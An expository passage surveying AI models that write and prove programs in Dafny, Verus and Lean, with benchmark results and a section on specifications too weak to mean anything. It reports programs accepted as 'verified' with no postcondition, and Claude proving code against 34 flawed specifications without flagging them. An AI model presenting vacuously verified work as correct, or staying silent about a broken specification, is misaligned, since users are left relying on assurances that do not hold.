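Several languages let a model write a program and prove it correct in the same file. In Dafny and in Verus, which checks Rust programs, the author writes a specification made up of preconditions that the inputs must satisfy and postconditions that the output must satisfy. The author then adds invariants and other hints, and a solver fills in the rest of the proof. In Lean, the author states the same kind of claim as an ordinary theorem and proves it.

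The program's design affects how hard the proof is. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Lean programs that find the largest number in a list. One compares the first item with the largest of the rest, and its proof is an induction that follows the specification almost word for word. The other keeps a running maximum. It is shorter and more common, but its proof needs a lemma that is not in the specification, covering every possible starting value. If a model writes the program first, this problem shows up only when the proof fails. Models solved 3.3 to 8.3 percentage points more tasks when they planned the program and the proof together than when they planned the program alone.

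Three collections of problems from 2025 became the usual tests:

- VERINA has 189 Lean problems. In *P³*, joint planning solved at least 4.6 percentage points more of them than a plain agent or one that wrote the program first, with each of four models. The number of attempts matters a great deal. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% after 10 calls to the model and 96.3% after 50.
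- The vericoding benchmark has 12,504 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Its makers also re-ran an older test, DafnyBench, in which models restore missing hints. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score rose from about 68% to 89%. *AxDafny* (2026) raised it to 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- CLEVER has 161 Lean problems. Its original paper reported one complete success, and by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 59.

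Even 59 out of 161 understates what the models could do. In CLEVER, a model turns an English description into a specification, proves it equivalent to a reference, then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 of them, the reference used "P and Q" where it should have used "if P then Q". For example, a specification might be meant to read "if i is a position in the list, then item i is at most the result". With "and", it requires every number to be a position in the list, so no program can satisfy it. Other references were too weak, and two problems depended on open mathematical conjectures. When Sosso and colleagues set aside four infeasible problems and allowed the model any reasonable specification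 of its own, Claude succeeded on 151 of the remaining 157. Claude judged which specifications were reasonable, though the researchers inspected its verdicts.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a larger and harder test released in May 2026, contains 1,006 contest problems in Rust, each with a specification and a Verus proof. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. When given the correct program and specification, it wrote a correct proof for only 13.8%. It got all three parts right from the description alone for 6.8%. On a sample of 200 problems, it had proved 20.5% after ten independent attempts and 48.5% after ten rounds of repair using error messages.

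Models from later in the year had little trouble with these proofs. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs and let it revise up to ten times. It proved 49, 18 of them on the first attempt. The benchmark's proofs had been public for months, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The researchers, who develop the verifier they were testing, also restated the whole benchmark in Lean, where nobody had published proofs of it. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort and above.

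One theorem is about a program that reverses the digits of a number. The program moves digits one at a time from the end of the input to the end of the result, so 123 and 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. Opus 5.5 found a suitable invariant, which is that finishing the reversal from any of these states gives the same answer. The human-reviewed Verus proof uses essentially the same invariant, which the agent had not received.

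Contest problems are short and come with everything the prover needs. When *SeVerus* (2026) removed supporting lemmas and other proof material from larger Rust projects, agents succeeded less often and cost more. Success also depends on the software around the model. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 of 100 software tasks with one set of tools and all 100 with another.

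### Verified programs that are wrong

When a model can't prove its program correct, the user finds out at once. But if the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and the program may still be wrong. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and consider three postconditions:

- "The result is at least 0." A program that always returns 0 satisfies this.
- "The result is at least as large as every item." For lists of positive numbers, a program that adds up the items satisfies this. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 15.
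- "The result is at least as large as every item, and it is in the list." Only the largest number satisfies this.

The flaw resembles a mistranslated theorem in mathematics, but programs have the advantage that anyone can run them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the first of these postconditions as an example and measure how often such flaws occur. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, which software then translates into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 attempts (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs would finish and perform no illegal operations, but nothing about their results. The model was following the example in the method's prompt, which has no postcondition either.

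Only 1,270 of the attempts passed an extended set of tests, so a coding tool that advertised its output as 99% verified would have been wrong about at least 355 of the accepted programs (22%).

Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system, which rejects a component unless a postcondition refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) for one set of problems failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) for a set from VeriContest. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that ran the tests, or a mistake in the tests could also be responsible. Of the 1,316 verified programs from VeriContest that passed their tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification.

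Human review doesn't catch every weak specification either. Experts had reviewed the specifications in VeriContest before Xie and colleagues tested them with a tool that turns each postcondition into a small program and runs it on deliberately wrong outputs. A complete postcondition should reject all of these outputs, but 60 accepted at least one. For example, one problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent, and its specification accepted −9 and −8. Models asked to write a proof are no more reliable at catching flaws. For 34 of CLEVER's flawed specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved it correct without reporting a problem.

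Ordinary tests and proofs miss different mistakes. Dafny accepts the program that always returns 0, but a test on the list 5, 3, 7 exposes it. Tests, however, cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. On HumanEval, at least 249 of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. If the shop lowered its minimum order to six but tested only orders of 12, 24 and 100, every test would pass. An attempt to prove that the program never divides by zero would fail, and the solver could return an order for six items as the counterexample.
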